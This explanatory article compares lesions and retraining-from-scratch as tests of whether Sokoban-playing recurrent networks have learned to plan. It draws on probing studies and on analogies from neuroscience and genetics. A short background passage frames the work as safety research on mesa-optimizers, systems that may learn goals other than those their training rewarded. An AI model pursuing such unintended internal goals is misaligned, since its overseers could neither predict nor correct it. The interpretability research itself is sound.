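# Test-time lesions and training-time removal of recurrence or memory as tests of learned planning

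## Background: recurrence, memory and the question of learned planning

Lesions and training-time removal are two ways to test what a component contributes to a neural network's behaviour. A lesion disables the component after training, and the network gets no further training to adjust. Training-time removal means training a network from the start without the component and comparing it with a network that has it. Researchers use both methods to test for learned planning, an ability to plan that a network acquires through training without being programmed to plan. The component they remove is usually the network's recurrence, which feeds its internal activations back in as input to later computation, or its memory, the activations it passes from one moment of play to the next.

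Most of the evidence comes from networks that learn the puzzle game Sokoban by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. The training is "model-free", meaning that the network receives no rules, no simulator to look ahead with, and no search procedure. It still learns to solve almost every ordinary level. It may work out a route before it moves, or it may have learned many good reactions to local patterns. If its memory holds a half-finished route, removing the memory should worsen its performance, but it is less clear how large the drop should be or what it would prove.

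Safety is another reason to study the question. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, link it to mesa-optimizers, AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Such a system may learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that locating plans inside a small network will help researchers identify what a network is planning for.

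### Sokoban and its levels

The player moves up, down, left or right on a grid of walls and floor, and must push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the player gets stuck. The game is PSPACE-complete in general, so computer scientists know of no efficient method for solving every level.

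Nearly all the studies use levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) released with *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Each level is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves 8 by 8 squares to play on. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, leave the ring out and describe the same game as 8 by 8. Finishing a level earns 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, and pushing it off loses 1. Each step also loses 0.01 points in the Guez and Bush studies and 0.1 in Taufeeque's. An episode ends after about 120 steps.

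The levels come in three sets. The unfiltered set comes straight from a level generator and has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels. The medium set (450,000 and 50,000) and the hard set (3,332 in all) keep only levels that trained agents had failed to solve. After two billion steps of training on unfiltered levels, the main network of Taufeeque and colleagues solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of medium ones, so the unfiltered set leaves hardly any room to measure improvement.

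### The DRC and its three routes for serial computation

That network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues built from standard parts. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with learned gates that control how much of its stored state it keeps and how much it overwrites. The convolutional version, the ConvLSTM, arranges this state like the game board, with a separate column of numbers for each square, and applies the same small filters across all squares. A DRC(D,N) stacks D ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack N times per move, with each run called a tick.

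Let $i_t$ be the observation at step $t$ after a few convolutional layers have encoded it, and let $s_t$ be the state of all the ConvLSTM layers at the end of that step. If $f$ stands for one tick, then the DRC computes $s_t$ by applying $f$ to the previous state N times, with the same observation each time. For N = 3:

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

A small output network then turns the final layer's activations into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. The term $s_{t-1}$ on the right is the carried state, the network's memory. In the usual DRC(3,3), it has 192 numbers per square, or 19,200 for a 10 by 10 board.

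Inside a tick, layer $d$ computes

$$(c_d^n, h_d^n) = \text{ConvLSTM}_d(i_t,\; c_d^{n-1},\; h_d^{n-1},\; h_{d-1}^n)$$

where $c$ is the layer's stored state, $h$ its output and $n$ the number of the tick. This line contains every way in which the DRC can build one piece of work on another. Computation runs through layers, because $h_{d-1}^n$ comes from the layer below in the same tick. It runs through ticks, because $c_d^{n-1}$ and $h_d^{n-1}$ come from the same layer one tick earlier. And it runs across environment steps, because at the first tick of a step there is no earlier tick to draw on, and the carried state from the previous step fills those two places. Ticks and memory therefore share the same wiring. An experimenter who cuts the wiring removes both, while one who only resets the state at the start of each step removes the memory and leaves the ticks alone.

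In the DRC(3,3), the top layer's output at one tick also feeds the bottom layer at the next, so three layers and three ticks make nine layer applications in sequence before every move. If state is carried between steps, this sequence can be ninety applications long by the tenth move. Without carried state it stays at nine for every move, which is still a fair amount of computation, and the count does not show that it is too little for a plan.

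| Network | Layers | Ticks per step | Layer applications per step | Carries state to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | 9 | yes |
| DRC(3,3), state reset every step | 3 | 3 | 9 | no |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 | 9 | yes |
| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | 9 | yes |
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The networks in the DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,1) rows run one tick per step, so they have no repetition within a move, but they are still fully recurrent because their state passes from each move to the next. The usual comparison network, the ResNet, has neither ticks nor carried state. It is a deep convolutional network with skip connections, in which all serial computation runs through layers. The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has nine blocks of three convolutions each, so it applies 27 convolutions in sequence despite having no recurrence.

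The length of the chain matters in Sokoban because each filter covers only 3 by 3 squares. A layer application therefore passes detailed information only to neighbouring squares, although a pooled summary of the whole board travels faster. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a trained DRC(3,3) and found filters that lengthen a planned path by a few squares per tick. Such a mechanism needs many ticks to plan a long route around several walls, possibly more than the three available before the first move.

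### Memory of the past and continued computation

A perfect Sokoban player could choose every move from the current frame alone. The frame shows the whole board, the rules are deterministic, and the best next push doesn't depend on how the boxes got where they are. In many other games, an agent needs memory because the screen doesn't show everything, such as a door it passed earlier or a card it has already seen.

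So whatever a Sokoban network gains from its carried state, it doesn't gain by recalling facts about the past. What the state can usefully hold is the result of work already done on the present puzzle, such as a path that reaches halfway from a box to a target. The carried state lets the network continue a computation that it would otherwise restart at every move. Guez and colleagues draw the same line when they remark that feedforward networks might match the repeated computation within a step but cannot cache planning steps from one move to the next. (There is one small exception. The frame doesn't show how many of the 120 steps have gone by, so a network could in principle use its state as a clock, though this should matter little early in a level.)

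Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) make the point more formally in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat computing time and the number of parameters as separate quantities, and prove that there are tasks on which every policy with less computing time does arbitrarily worse than the optimal policy, even though the current state determines the right action. A player who can't finish the calculation in time is in effect playing with part of the board hidden, even when all of it is visible. They suggest, but don't directly test, that this may be why researchers have often found memory useful in tasks that in theory don't need it.

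The cleanest evidence that DRCs continue their computation comes from thinking steps, extra steps in which the agent sees the same observation and its actions have no effect. Since no new information arrives, any benefit must come from further processing. Guez and colleagues inserted up to ten thinking steps at the start of medium levels, and the solve rate of trained DRCs rose by about 5%. A plainer LSTM, whose state isn't laid out like the board, showed no such gain, so a recurrent network doesn't necessarily use its recurrence this way. Taufeeque and colleagues found a 4.7% improvement with six thinking steps and a slight decline beyond sixteen.

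They also found that their agent gets extra computation time by occasionally walking in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first few steps of a level, although every step reduces its reward. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations, to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms) rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, against 0.60 at comparable steps outside them. When they replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most circles seem to serve the computation, though some look accidental.

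At the end of a circle, the frame is identical to the one at its start. A network that carried no state between steps and always took its top-rated move would therefore repeat the same moves forever. The DRC eventually leaves the circle, and only its carried state can explain why.

### What counts as planning

Continued computation may not be planning, and the Sokoban researchers don't all define planning the same way. Guez and colleagues define it by behaviour. They say a planning agent generalises easily across a huge range of situations, learns from relatively little data, and makes good use of extra thinking time. They deliberately chose this over definitions that require an explicit look-ahead inside the agent. They question whether a definition should exclude a deep network that has learned to imitate such a look-ahead almost perfectly, just because of how it works inside.

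Anyone can run the behavioural test on any agent, but Bush and colleagues object that complicated learned heuristics might pass it too. They require that the agent form plans, which they take to be sequences of potential future actions, that it evaluate these plans by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does. This is close to the usual definition in reinforcement learning, except that the agent doesn't need an explicit model of the world, as long as it predicts consequences somehow.

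Their evidence for the three conditions is uneven. For the first, they trained linear probes on the 32 numbers that a layer stores at a single square. These probes predicted where the agent would later walk and push boxes far better than probes trained on the raw board. For the third, they added the probes' vectors to the activations and steered the agent onto a longer route than it would have chosen. Intervening on the final layer successfully redirected the agent's path in 98.8% of specially built levels and a box in 80.6%. The intervention is essential because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. The case for evaluation rests more on examples in which the decoded plan first takes an obvious route, runs into an obstacle and then changes.

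Finding a plan is also easier than explaining where it comes from. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their findings. The agents recovered about 8 of the 11 findings on average. They did best on the probing results and missed the finding that plans grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

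Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish plans from search, though the word "planning" is often used for both. They defined a plan in 2024 as a sequence of future actions. A network represents a plan causally if a simple model can read it from the activations and if changing the activations changes the plan accordingly. Search is a procedure that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. A network could represent a plan without using search, for instance by producing one route and gradually repairing it.

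A plan is a representation of a sequence of future actions or their effects, such as the path a box will take. Planning is choosing actions by forming plans and evaluating their predicted consequences. Search is planning that generates several candidate plans, compares them and picks one.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had strong evidence that the DRC forms a plan but little evidence that it searches. They could not find a representation of how good each candidate plan was, and they reported the absence of search with low confidence. Their 2025 study of the same network found much stronger evidence of search. They traced how path fragments grow from boxes and targets, how obstacles send negative activation back along a path and erase it, and how rival paths for one box suppress each other until only the strongest is left. In one level with two equally good routes, both were active at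 first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers zeroed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

Generating competing paths and selecting among them meets most of their earlier definition of search. The network evaluates paths more crudely than a textbook algorithm does. Its activations don't encode path length, and it tends to select short paths simply because they connect the box and target first.

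## What each design measures

The evidence that a DRC builds and compares paths came from looking inside the network. Removing a component is a less precise test because it only compares scores with and without that component. The meaning of the difference depends on whether the network had a chance to learn to work without it.

Let $J$ be a network's average performance on a fixed set of test levels, for instance the share it solves. Training with the component produces the weights $\theta_{\text{with}}$, and training without it produces $\theta_{\text{without}}$. "On" and "off" show whether the component works during the test. Then

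$$\text{lesion effect} = J(\theta_{\text{with}}, \text{on}) - J(\theta_{\text{with}}, \text{off})$$

$$\text{retraining gap} = J(\theta_{\text{with}}, \text{on}) - J(\theta_{\text{without}}, \text{off})$$

Researchers call both procedures "ablation". Tian (2026) notes in *Beyond receptive fields* that the word tends to mean a lesion in interpretability work and retraining in the tables of architecture papers, so readers often have to check the methods to know which quantity a paper reports.

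### One set of weights, or an architecture and its training

The lesion effect is how much a trained network's performance changes when a component is disabled and the weights stay the same. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), the experimenter should replace the component's value with one that carries no information about the input, and change nothing else in the model. The result applies only to that network, because another with the same architecture and solve rate may rely on the component much more, or hardly at all.

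In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) measure how much prediction models rely on an input variable. They scramble the variable and divide the model's error by its error on intact data, so a ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't use the variable. They then find the lowest and highest ratios among all models that predict almost equally well. The range can be wide, and they had no general way to compute it for neural networks. An experimenter can at least train several networks from different random seeds, lesion each one and compare the effects.

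The retraining gap, the difference in performance between networks trained with and without a component, depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. Each network's weights are the best that one algorithm found with a certain amount of data, tuning and luck, not the best possible. A component can therefore contribute to the gap by making good weights easier to find.

Most language models have positional embeddings, which tell the network where each word stands in the text. Earlier work had proved that a network can reconstruct the positions without them. Even so, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, found that models without them did worse throughout training, and traced this to weaker learning signals early on. They then trained a model with the embeddings for 14,000 steps, removed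 them, and trained it for 2,000 more. It matched the ordinary model and beat one trained without them for all 16,000 steps. This design mixes a lesion with retraining. The finished model could do without the embeddings, so the model that never had them did worse because it was harder to train.

Subtracting the two formulas gives a useful check, because the intact network drops out:

$$\text{lesion effect} - \text{retraining gap} = J(\theta_{\text{without}}, \text{off}) - J(\theta_{\text{with}}, \text{off})$$

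The right-hand side is the amount by which a network trained without the component outperforms the lesioned one. Suppose both networks have the same architecture once the component is off, as when an experimenter resets a DRC's carried state at every step in both. Training without the component could then have found the lesioned network's weights. Perfect training would never find worse weights than these, so the retraining gap could never exceed the lesion effect. If the gap does exceed it, the lesioned network already has better weights than the retrained one. The argument doesn't extend to a DRC and a ResNet, because the weights of one don't fit the other.

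### Four combinations of results

Each quantity can be large or small. The solve rates below are invented.

| Outcome | Intact | Lesioned | Trained without | Lesion effect | Retraining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on but replaceable | 95% | 40% | 93% | 55 points | 2 points |
| Relied on and hard to replace | 95% | 40% | 50% | 55 points | 45 points |
| Useful for learning but not for acting, or backed up | 95% | 92% | 60% | 3 points | 35 points |
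| No sign of a role | 95% | 94% | 94% | 1 point | 1 point |

The top two rows have the same lesion effect, and Tian produced almost exactly this pair by removing the same components from two versions of a network. The networks label every position along a sequence, such as a stretch of genome, and the components are blocks that let them use information from distant positions. The versions differed only in their normalization layers, which rescale activations. In one version, these layers used averages over the whole sequence. Removing the blocks after training lowered accuracy by 41.0 percentage points, while training without them lowered it by 4.5. In another version, the layers used averages at each position alone, and the drops were 43.7 and 37.4 points.

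Normalization layers that average over the whole sequence give each position information about all the others, which provides a second route for sharing information besides the blocks. Each block contains its own normalization layers, so removing the blocks from a trained network also removes part of this second route. A network trained without the blocks learns to get the same summary of the sequence from its remaining normalization layers. When the normalization layers process each position separately, there is no second route, and the blocks are hard to replace.

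If removing a component at test time hurts a network's performance, but a network trained without that component performs as well as the original, then the original network depends on the component and the task doesn't require it at that level of performance. These results don't show how the second network manages without it. In Sokoban, a network that carries no state between moves might plan afresh at each move through its layers, or it might have learned to react well without planning.

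A component that is relied on and hard to replace supplies something that the rest of the architecture didn't learn to supply. The evidence covers only the architectures and training runs that someone tried, so it doesn't show that the task requires the component. Even a simple component can produce effects about as large as possible in both tests. *FADO* (2026) describes a network that produces causal explanations from tables of data and uses a label to mark the target column. When retrained without the label, the network learned nothing. When the researchers pointed the label at the wrong column in the trained network, its accuracy collapsed.

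When the lesion effect is small and the retraining gap is large, the trained network performs well without the component, but a network trained from scratch without it performs poorly. *MemHarness* (2026) reports this pattern in a language-model agent that adapts memories of earlier tasks to the current one. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the full agent succeeded 85.2% of the time, and 83.0% with its memory switched off. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone succeeded 76.4% of the time, so most of the benefit of memory had gone into the weights during training.

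The most instructive example removes planning itself. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns a model of its environment and searches through possible futures before each move. Its designers built the search in, so it is known to plan. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested it on eight tasks, including Sokoban, and scaled the scores so that a random network got 0% and the full system 100%. With search throughout training but none at test time, the median score was 90.3%. A version that looked only one step ahead during training and didn't search at test time got 46.7%. The lesion effect is therefore about 10 points and the retraining gap about 53.

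MuZero trains its policy network to predict the moves that the search will choose, and by the end of training the policy chooses well enough without search on most tasks. The exceptions were Go and a balancing task called Acrobot, where search at test time helped considerably. The full system searched before every move, but someone who knew only the effect of the lesion might have concluded that it did little planning.

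A small lesion effect can also come from redundancy. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger the rapid eye movements called saccades. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, animals that permanently lose one of the areas have only temporary difficulties, while animals that lose both have lasting ones. Both areas are in use, but each can compensate for the loss of the other. Lesioning single components would miss this kind of redundancy in a network too.

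For the same reason, the bottom row of the table reads "no sign of a role" rather than "no role". The intact network may have a backup for the component, and the network trained without the component may have learned to rely on that backup from the start. Even if the component does nothing, the network might plan elsewhere, such as in the layers that a DRC applies within each move.

### The missing premise

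None of the four outcomes says anything about planning on its own. The argument that researchers want to make has three steps:

1. Performance falls when the component is off.
2. The component carries the network's planning, and the fall comes from losing it.
3. Therefore the network's performance depended on planning.

The lesion establishes step 1, but step 2 needs other evidence. Step 2 is easy to overlook because the choice of component already suggests it. For example, researchers who lesion recurrence in a Sokoban network already suspect that it holds plans.

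Bush and colleagues' probes and interventions supply part of step 2. They decoded their agent's plans from the stored state $c$, which it carries from step to step. To find out when this use of the state appears, they gave the agent thinking steps at checkpoints throughout training and compared how well the plans decoded at the first and fifteenth ticks predicted its later actions. The agent learned during training to improve its plan over these thinking steps. This is good evidence that the carried state holds a plan in progress.

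The state may hold more than a plan, and if a reset erases three other useful things along with the plan, the lesion effect covers all four. The effect understates the plan's contribution if the network can rebuild the plan within a few ticks. So even with step 2 mostly in place, the number of points lost doesn't measure how much the network plans.

### "The lesion hurts, so it planned"

This inference skips step 2. A Sokoban network could react only to local patterns, always take its top-rated move, and use its carried state to remember its last few moves so that it can stop walking back and forth. If an experimenter reset the state at every step, the network would get stuck in circles and fail many levels, perhaps most of the long ones, even though it never had a plan. Similarly, in the foraging tasks of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), agents without recurrence got trapped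 in inefficient loops and survived for a much shorter time. This shows that memory mattered in those tasks, but an agent may need memory simply to avoid retracing its steps.

Damage that grows with level difficulty does not necessarily show that a lesion hit planning. After a smaller cut to Tian's trained sequence-labelling networks, the share of above-chance accuracy that survived fell from 79% on the easiest version of the task to 28% on the hardest. For networks trained without the same blocks, it fell only from 97% to 90%. The steep decline therefore came mostly from the cut disrupting the trained networks, but it could easily have been mistaken for a growing need for long-range context.

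The inference can also fail if a lesion disturbs parts that the experimenter didn't mean to touch. In neuroscience, the best-known demonstration is *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015), which compared temporarily silencing a brain area with permanently destroying it and found that silencing did more harm.

In one study, rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each settled into its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier experiments had shown that this skill survives destruction of the motor cortex. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. The injections severely disrupted the rats' timing and movements. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later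 it performed as well as before.

The researchers looked for the cause in zebra finches, where an area called Nif sends input to HVC, an area that controls the timing of song. Five birds that had permanently lost Nif on both sides sang again two days later, and their songs sounded much as they had before. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, the songs broke down within about 20 minutes into something like the babble of young birds. Injections slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the drug leaking into HVC didn't explain the breakdown.

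The team then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC, and got nearly complete lesions in four birds. Activity in HVC dropped at once and changed its pattern during song. Some of the birds' first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. Over the next days both the activity and the song returned to normal, although part of the recovery in HVC happened overnight, when the birds weren't singing. A plausible explanation, based on a computer model of HVC, is that losing the input from Nif leaves many neurons just short of firing until they adjust their own sensitivity.

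Otchy and colleagues call an area "instructive" for a behaviour if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. They call it "permissive" if the behaviour currently needs its activity but none of its information. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song. The carried state of a neural network could also be permissive, if later layers work badly without activations of a certain size. A frozen network also cannot recover slowly over days, though some networks partly compensate within a single pass. A lesioned network is therefore more like the finch 20 minutes after the injection than the finch two days after surgery, and a good deal of its lesion effect may come from disruption rather than lost information.

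Temporary silencing doesn't always mislead. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that animals needed their cortex to reach for a food pellet, and suggests that aiming at an object in space may require it where timing two lever presses doesn't. The stage of learning also matters. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced two inputs to the striatum, a deeper brain area involved in movement. Rats couldn't learn the lever skill without the input from motor cortex, but once they had learned it, they performed just as well without that input. Silencing the input from the thalamus destroyed the learned skill and stopped the rats from relearning it. In the table's terms, the cortical input was useful for learning but not for acting, and the thalamic input was relied on and hard to replace.

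### "The memoryless network does as well, so the original did not plan"

The network trained without memory is a separate network with its own weights. Its success shows that those weights can solve the task without memory, but the original network may still use its memory to plan every time it plays.

Geneticists met this problem when they began to compare knockdowns, which block a gene's product but leave the gene intact, with knockouts, which damage the gene itself. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, studied egfl7, a zebrafish gene that helps build blood vessels. Embryos developed severe vessel defects when they received a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops the gene's RNA from producing protein. Fish with two badly damaged copies of the gene looked normal, apart from brain bleeds in fewer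 than 5%, and grew into fertile adults.

To test whether the morpholino was causing vessel defects because it was toxic, and not because it blocked the gene, the researchers injected it into the offspring of parents that each carried one damaged copy of the gene. They then picked out 32 embryos with vessel defects. If the morpholino had harmed all embryos alike, about eight of the 32 should have been full mutants, but only three were. The mutants were partly protected, which makes sense if the morpholino works by removing a protein that they already lacked. A different knockdown method, which reduced the gene's RNA by about 60%, also caused vessel defects.

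The researchers then compared more than 6,000 proteins and found that Emilin3a was over five times as abundant in the mutants as in normal fish, but did not rise significantly after the knockdown. Emilins share an important section with the missing protein, and when the researchers injected RNA for Emilin2 or Emilin3 along with the morpholino, a significant proportion of embryos escaped the circulation defects. The mutants looked healthy because related genes had at least partly compensated for the loss of egfl7, so their health was not evidence that the gene does nothing in normal fish.

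The comparison with neural networks has limits. Rossi and colleagues injected the morpholino at the one-cell stage, so both groups of fish developed without most of the protein, whereas a test-time lesion comes after training. Compensation also has a different trigger. Max Planck PhDnet's *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019) describes an egfl7 mutant that produces no defective RNA, and this fish didn't compensate and had severe vessel defects. The fish therefore seem to respond to the defective RNA and not to the loss of the gene's function. A network that trains without memory compensates for a more direct reason, since training favours whatever weights earn more reward. Zebrafish also don't compensate reliably. The review *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* attributes many mismatches between knockdowns and knockouts to toxic or off-target effects rather than compensation.

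Equal performance without memory weakens one common argument for planning, that a high solve rate is a sign of planning because Sokoban is too hard to play well otherwise. If a memoryless network matches the original network's solve rate, and an experimenter separately shows that it does so without planning, the solve rate no longer counts as evidence that the original plans. The plans that Bush and colleagues decoded and altered would still be equally good evidence, since they never depended on the solve rate.

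## Cutting recurrence or memory in a trained network

To measure the effect of a lesion, an experimenter first chooses which connections to cut and what values to feed the network in place of the signals they carried. The experimenter then runs the intact and lesioned networks on the same levels, with the same step limit and the same rule for picking moves, and adds control lesions that should not affect planning. The weights stay fixed throughout, without even brief fine-tuning after the cut.

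### Choosing the cut

The simplest cut resets the carried state at every step. In the DRC(3,3), the update becomes

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_0, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the network starts each level. The network loses all its memory but keeps its layers and ticks, which may be enough for a short plan.

A milder version resets the state only every $k$ steps. Repeating the test with larger values of $k$ shows how performance changes with the amount of earlier computation the network can use. The agent is weakest right after each reset, when a single bad push can lose the level. To avoid this, the experimenter can rebuild the state before every move by starting from $s_0$ and running the network through the last $k$ observations. Every move after the first few then uses exactly $k$ steps of computation, but the test takes $k$ times as much computation overall.

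Reducing the number of ticks does not remove the layers or the carried state. A DRC(3,3) that runs one tick per step does a third of its usual computation before each move, but it does not permanently lose any ability. If the experimenter adds two thinking steps before every move, the one-tick network computes exactly what the intact network does, because a tick on the same observation is the same operation whichever step it belongs to.

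Stopping the network after one tick can do damage unrelated to planning. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found channels, each holding one number per board square, that pick out the agent's next move at the second tick. Other channels spread that move across the whole board at the last tick, where the output network reads it. A network stopped after one tick may therefore hold a good plan and still make a poor move. Reading the plan from the activations after each tick would show whether this has happened.

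Stopping early makes more sense in a network that learned to stop at different times. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that applies the same block to the current board up to 16 times, halts once its move probabilities settle, and carries nothing over to the next step. They then trained probes to predict the pushes of an optimal solution. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.75 for the next push, from 0.30 to 0.45 for the fourth, and only from 0.27 to 0.30 for the sixteenth. Cutting loops should therefore damage the network's next few pushes much more than its rough representation of distant ones. Rusch and colleagues also report that versions with four or eight loops did substantially worse, but they trained each version with its own number of loops, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of cutting loops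 from a trained network.

An experimenter can also cut only part of the memory. A ConvLSTM layer passes on its stored state $c$ and its output $h$, so silencing $c$ alone still lets $h$ carry information to the next step. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced $c$ with its average at the first tick of every step, in all three layers, the solve rate fell by 21.3%. Doing the same to the forget gate, which controls how much of $c$ survives, lowered it by only 2.7%. They conclude that the network carries most of its memory through $h$. This is compatible with Bush and colleagues' decoding of plans from $c$ in their own DRC. In the network that Taufeeque's team studied, $c$ and $h$ look very similar, so a probe can find a plan in one even if the network mainly uses the other to carry it forward.

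The narrowest cut silences only the channels that seem to hold the plan. Researchers have to identify those channels first, and the network can still carry information in all the others.

| Cut | Layers | Ticks | Carried state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the state every step | open | open | closed |
| Reset the state every $k$ steps | open | open | open for up to $k$ steps |
| Run one tick per step | open | closed | open |
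| Silence only $c$ between steps | open | open | open through $h$ |
| Silence only the plan channels between steps | open | open | open through other channels |
| Cut all recurrent connections | open | closed | closed |

The network still receives the board as input under all of these cuts. The board shows where earlier pushes left the boxes, so a network without memory can continue from a puzzle that its own moves have already partly solved. This alone could keep the effect of the lesion small, even in a network that plans.

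### Choosing the replacement value

Lesions usually replace activations with zeros, but zero isn't always neutral. In the DRC's plan channels, a strong positive activation means that a box will leave the square in a particular direction, while a negative one marks an obstacle and helps erase routes that run into it. Zeroing such a channel removes both the planned route and the information about obstacles.

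An average over many levels keeps the activations at a typical size, but it can produce a pattern that no real level would, such as a faint path in every direction at once. When Taufeeque and colleagues averaged $h$ as they had averaged $c$, the network solved no levels. The loss of stored plans can hardly explain this by itself, because the network has no stored plan at the first move of any level, and some levels are easy. The average pattern probably disrupted the layers that take it as input.

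The third option is to replace the state with one from another level. Its activations are realistic but contain a plan for the wrong board, so the lesion misleads the agent as well as removing its plan. This should have a larger effect than a reset. It can also be more informative, because an agent that starts to follow the other level's route must be acting on a plan in its state.

Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes into the network's starting state for a level with one box. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each lacked only its last two squares. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network continued the partial routes already in its state, which is direct evidence that the state can hold a plan in progress.

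Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to put all these replacement values on one scale. They studied language models that judge whether a statement is true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail. Let a neuron's activation be $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint between the two values, and let $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then gives a dose of

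$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes its information about whether the statement is true, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2, so setting the neuron to 2 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to 0 looks like a deletion, but it gives a dose of −2, which makes the neuron signal "false" more strongly than the false statement does. Replacing the activation with an average gives a dose near 0 over all pairs taken together, but pairs whose two activations are close can receive very large doses. If the replacement value comes from another input, the dose depends on which input the experimenter draws.

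The scale requires pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, and nobody seems to have built it for a Sokoban network. A rough substitute is to shrink the carried state in stages, to three quarters of its size, then half, then a quarter. If performance declines steadily, the effect of setting the state to zero can be taken roughly at face value. A sudden collapse at one size would suggest that the later layers have stopped working properly.

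### Resetting to the initial state in Sokoban

Most lesions put a network into an internal state that never occurred in training. In Sokoban, resetting the network to its initial state $s_0$ largely avoids this problem. The network starts every level in $s_0$, and a board in the middle of a level is itself a Sokoban puzzle, so a reset is equivalent to presenting the current board as a new level. In a game with hidden information, the same reset would also erase facts about things no longer on the screen.

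The match is imperfect because a board late in a level differs from a typical starting board. Several boxes may already be on their targets, and a mistake may have made the puzzle unsolvable, although a new level always has a solution. A network that has just been reset also has to detect these conditions within a single step.

Resetting the agent's state at every step causes a bigger problem. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes in 2024, they left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. With constant resets, the plan never develops beyond the first of those steps. The agent also behaves as the intact agent does on its first step, which sometimes means walking away from the boxes to gain time. It can then circle until the episode ends and fail the level without making a bad push.

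Resets can also undo a choice between equally good routes. In one test level with two such routes, even the intact agent took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. An agent without memory has to choose again at every square, so it could go back and forth for much longer even though it can still find a route.

The experimenter can separate these problems by looking at how the agent fails. If the level is still solvable when time runs out, the agent was probably stalling or going in circles. If a box is stuck, the agent made an irreversible mistake, the kind planning should prevent. A conventional solver can check whether the level is still solvable. The one Taufeeque and colleagues used took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor.

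Another check is to insert several thinking steps after every reset, before the agent moves. If the state contained only work on the current puzzle, the network should be able to rebuild most of it from the board, and performance should recover. If performance stays low, the state held something the board couldn't supply, such as the choice between two equal routes.

No published experiment seems to have reset the whole carried state of a trained DRC and reported how many levels it still solves. This is surprising, since the test needs only a few lines of code and the trained networks are public. The closest published lesions remove the memory of selected channels.

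### Lesions of the channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) inspected by hand all 96 output channels of the DRC(3,3), 32 in each of its three layers. They classified 59 as path channels, of which 20 show where boxes will go, 10 show where the agent will go, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight encode the next move, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 had no clear meaning.

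To test this classification, they removed each group's memory of anything older than one step. They zeroed the chosen channels as of the previous step, then recomputed their values from the previous observation and used these in the current step. This lesion disrupts the network less than zeroing the channels outright, because it keeps activations close to those that occurred in training.

| Channels that lose their long-term memory | Number of channels | Drop in solve rate | Medium levels still solved (approx.) |
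|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 32% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 45% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 69% |

The drops appear to be percentages of the intact network's solve rate, since a drop of 100% in the same paper means that no levels were solved. The last column applies them to the 76.6% of medium levels that the intact network solves.

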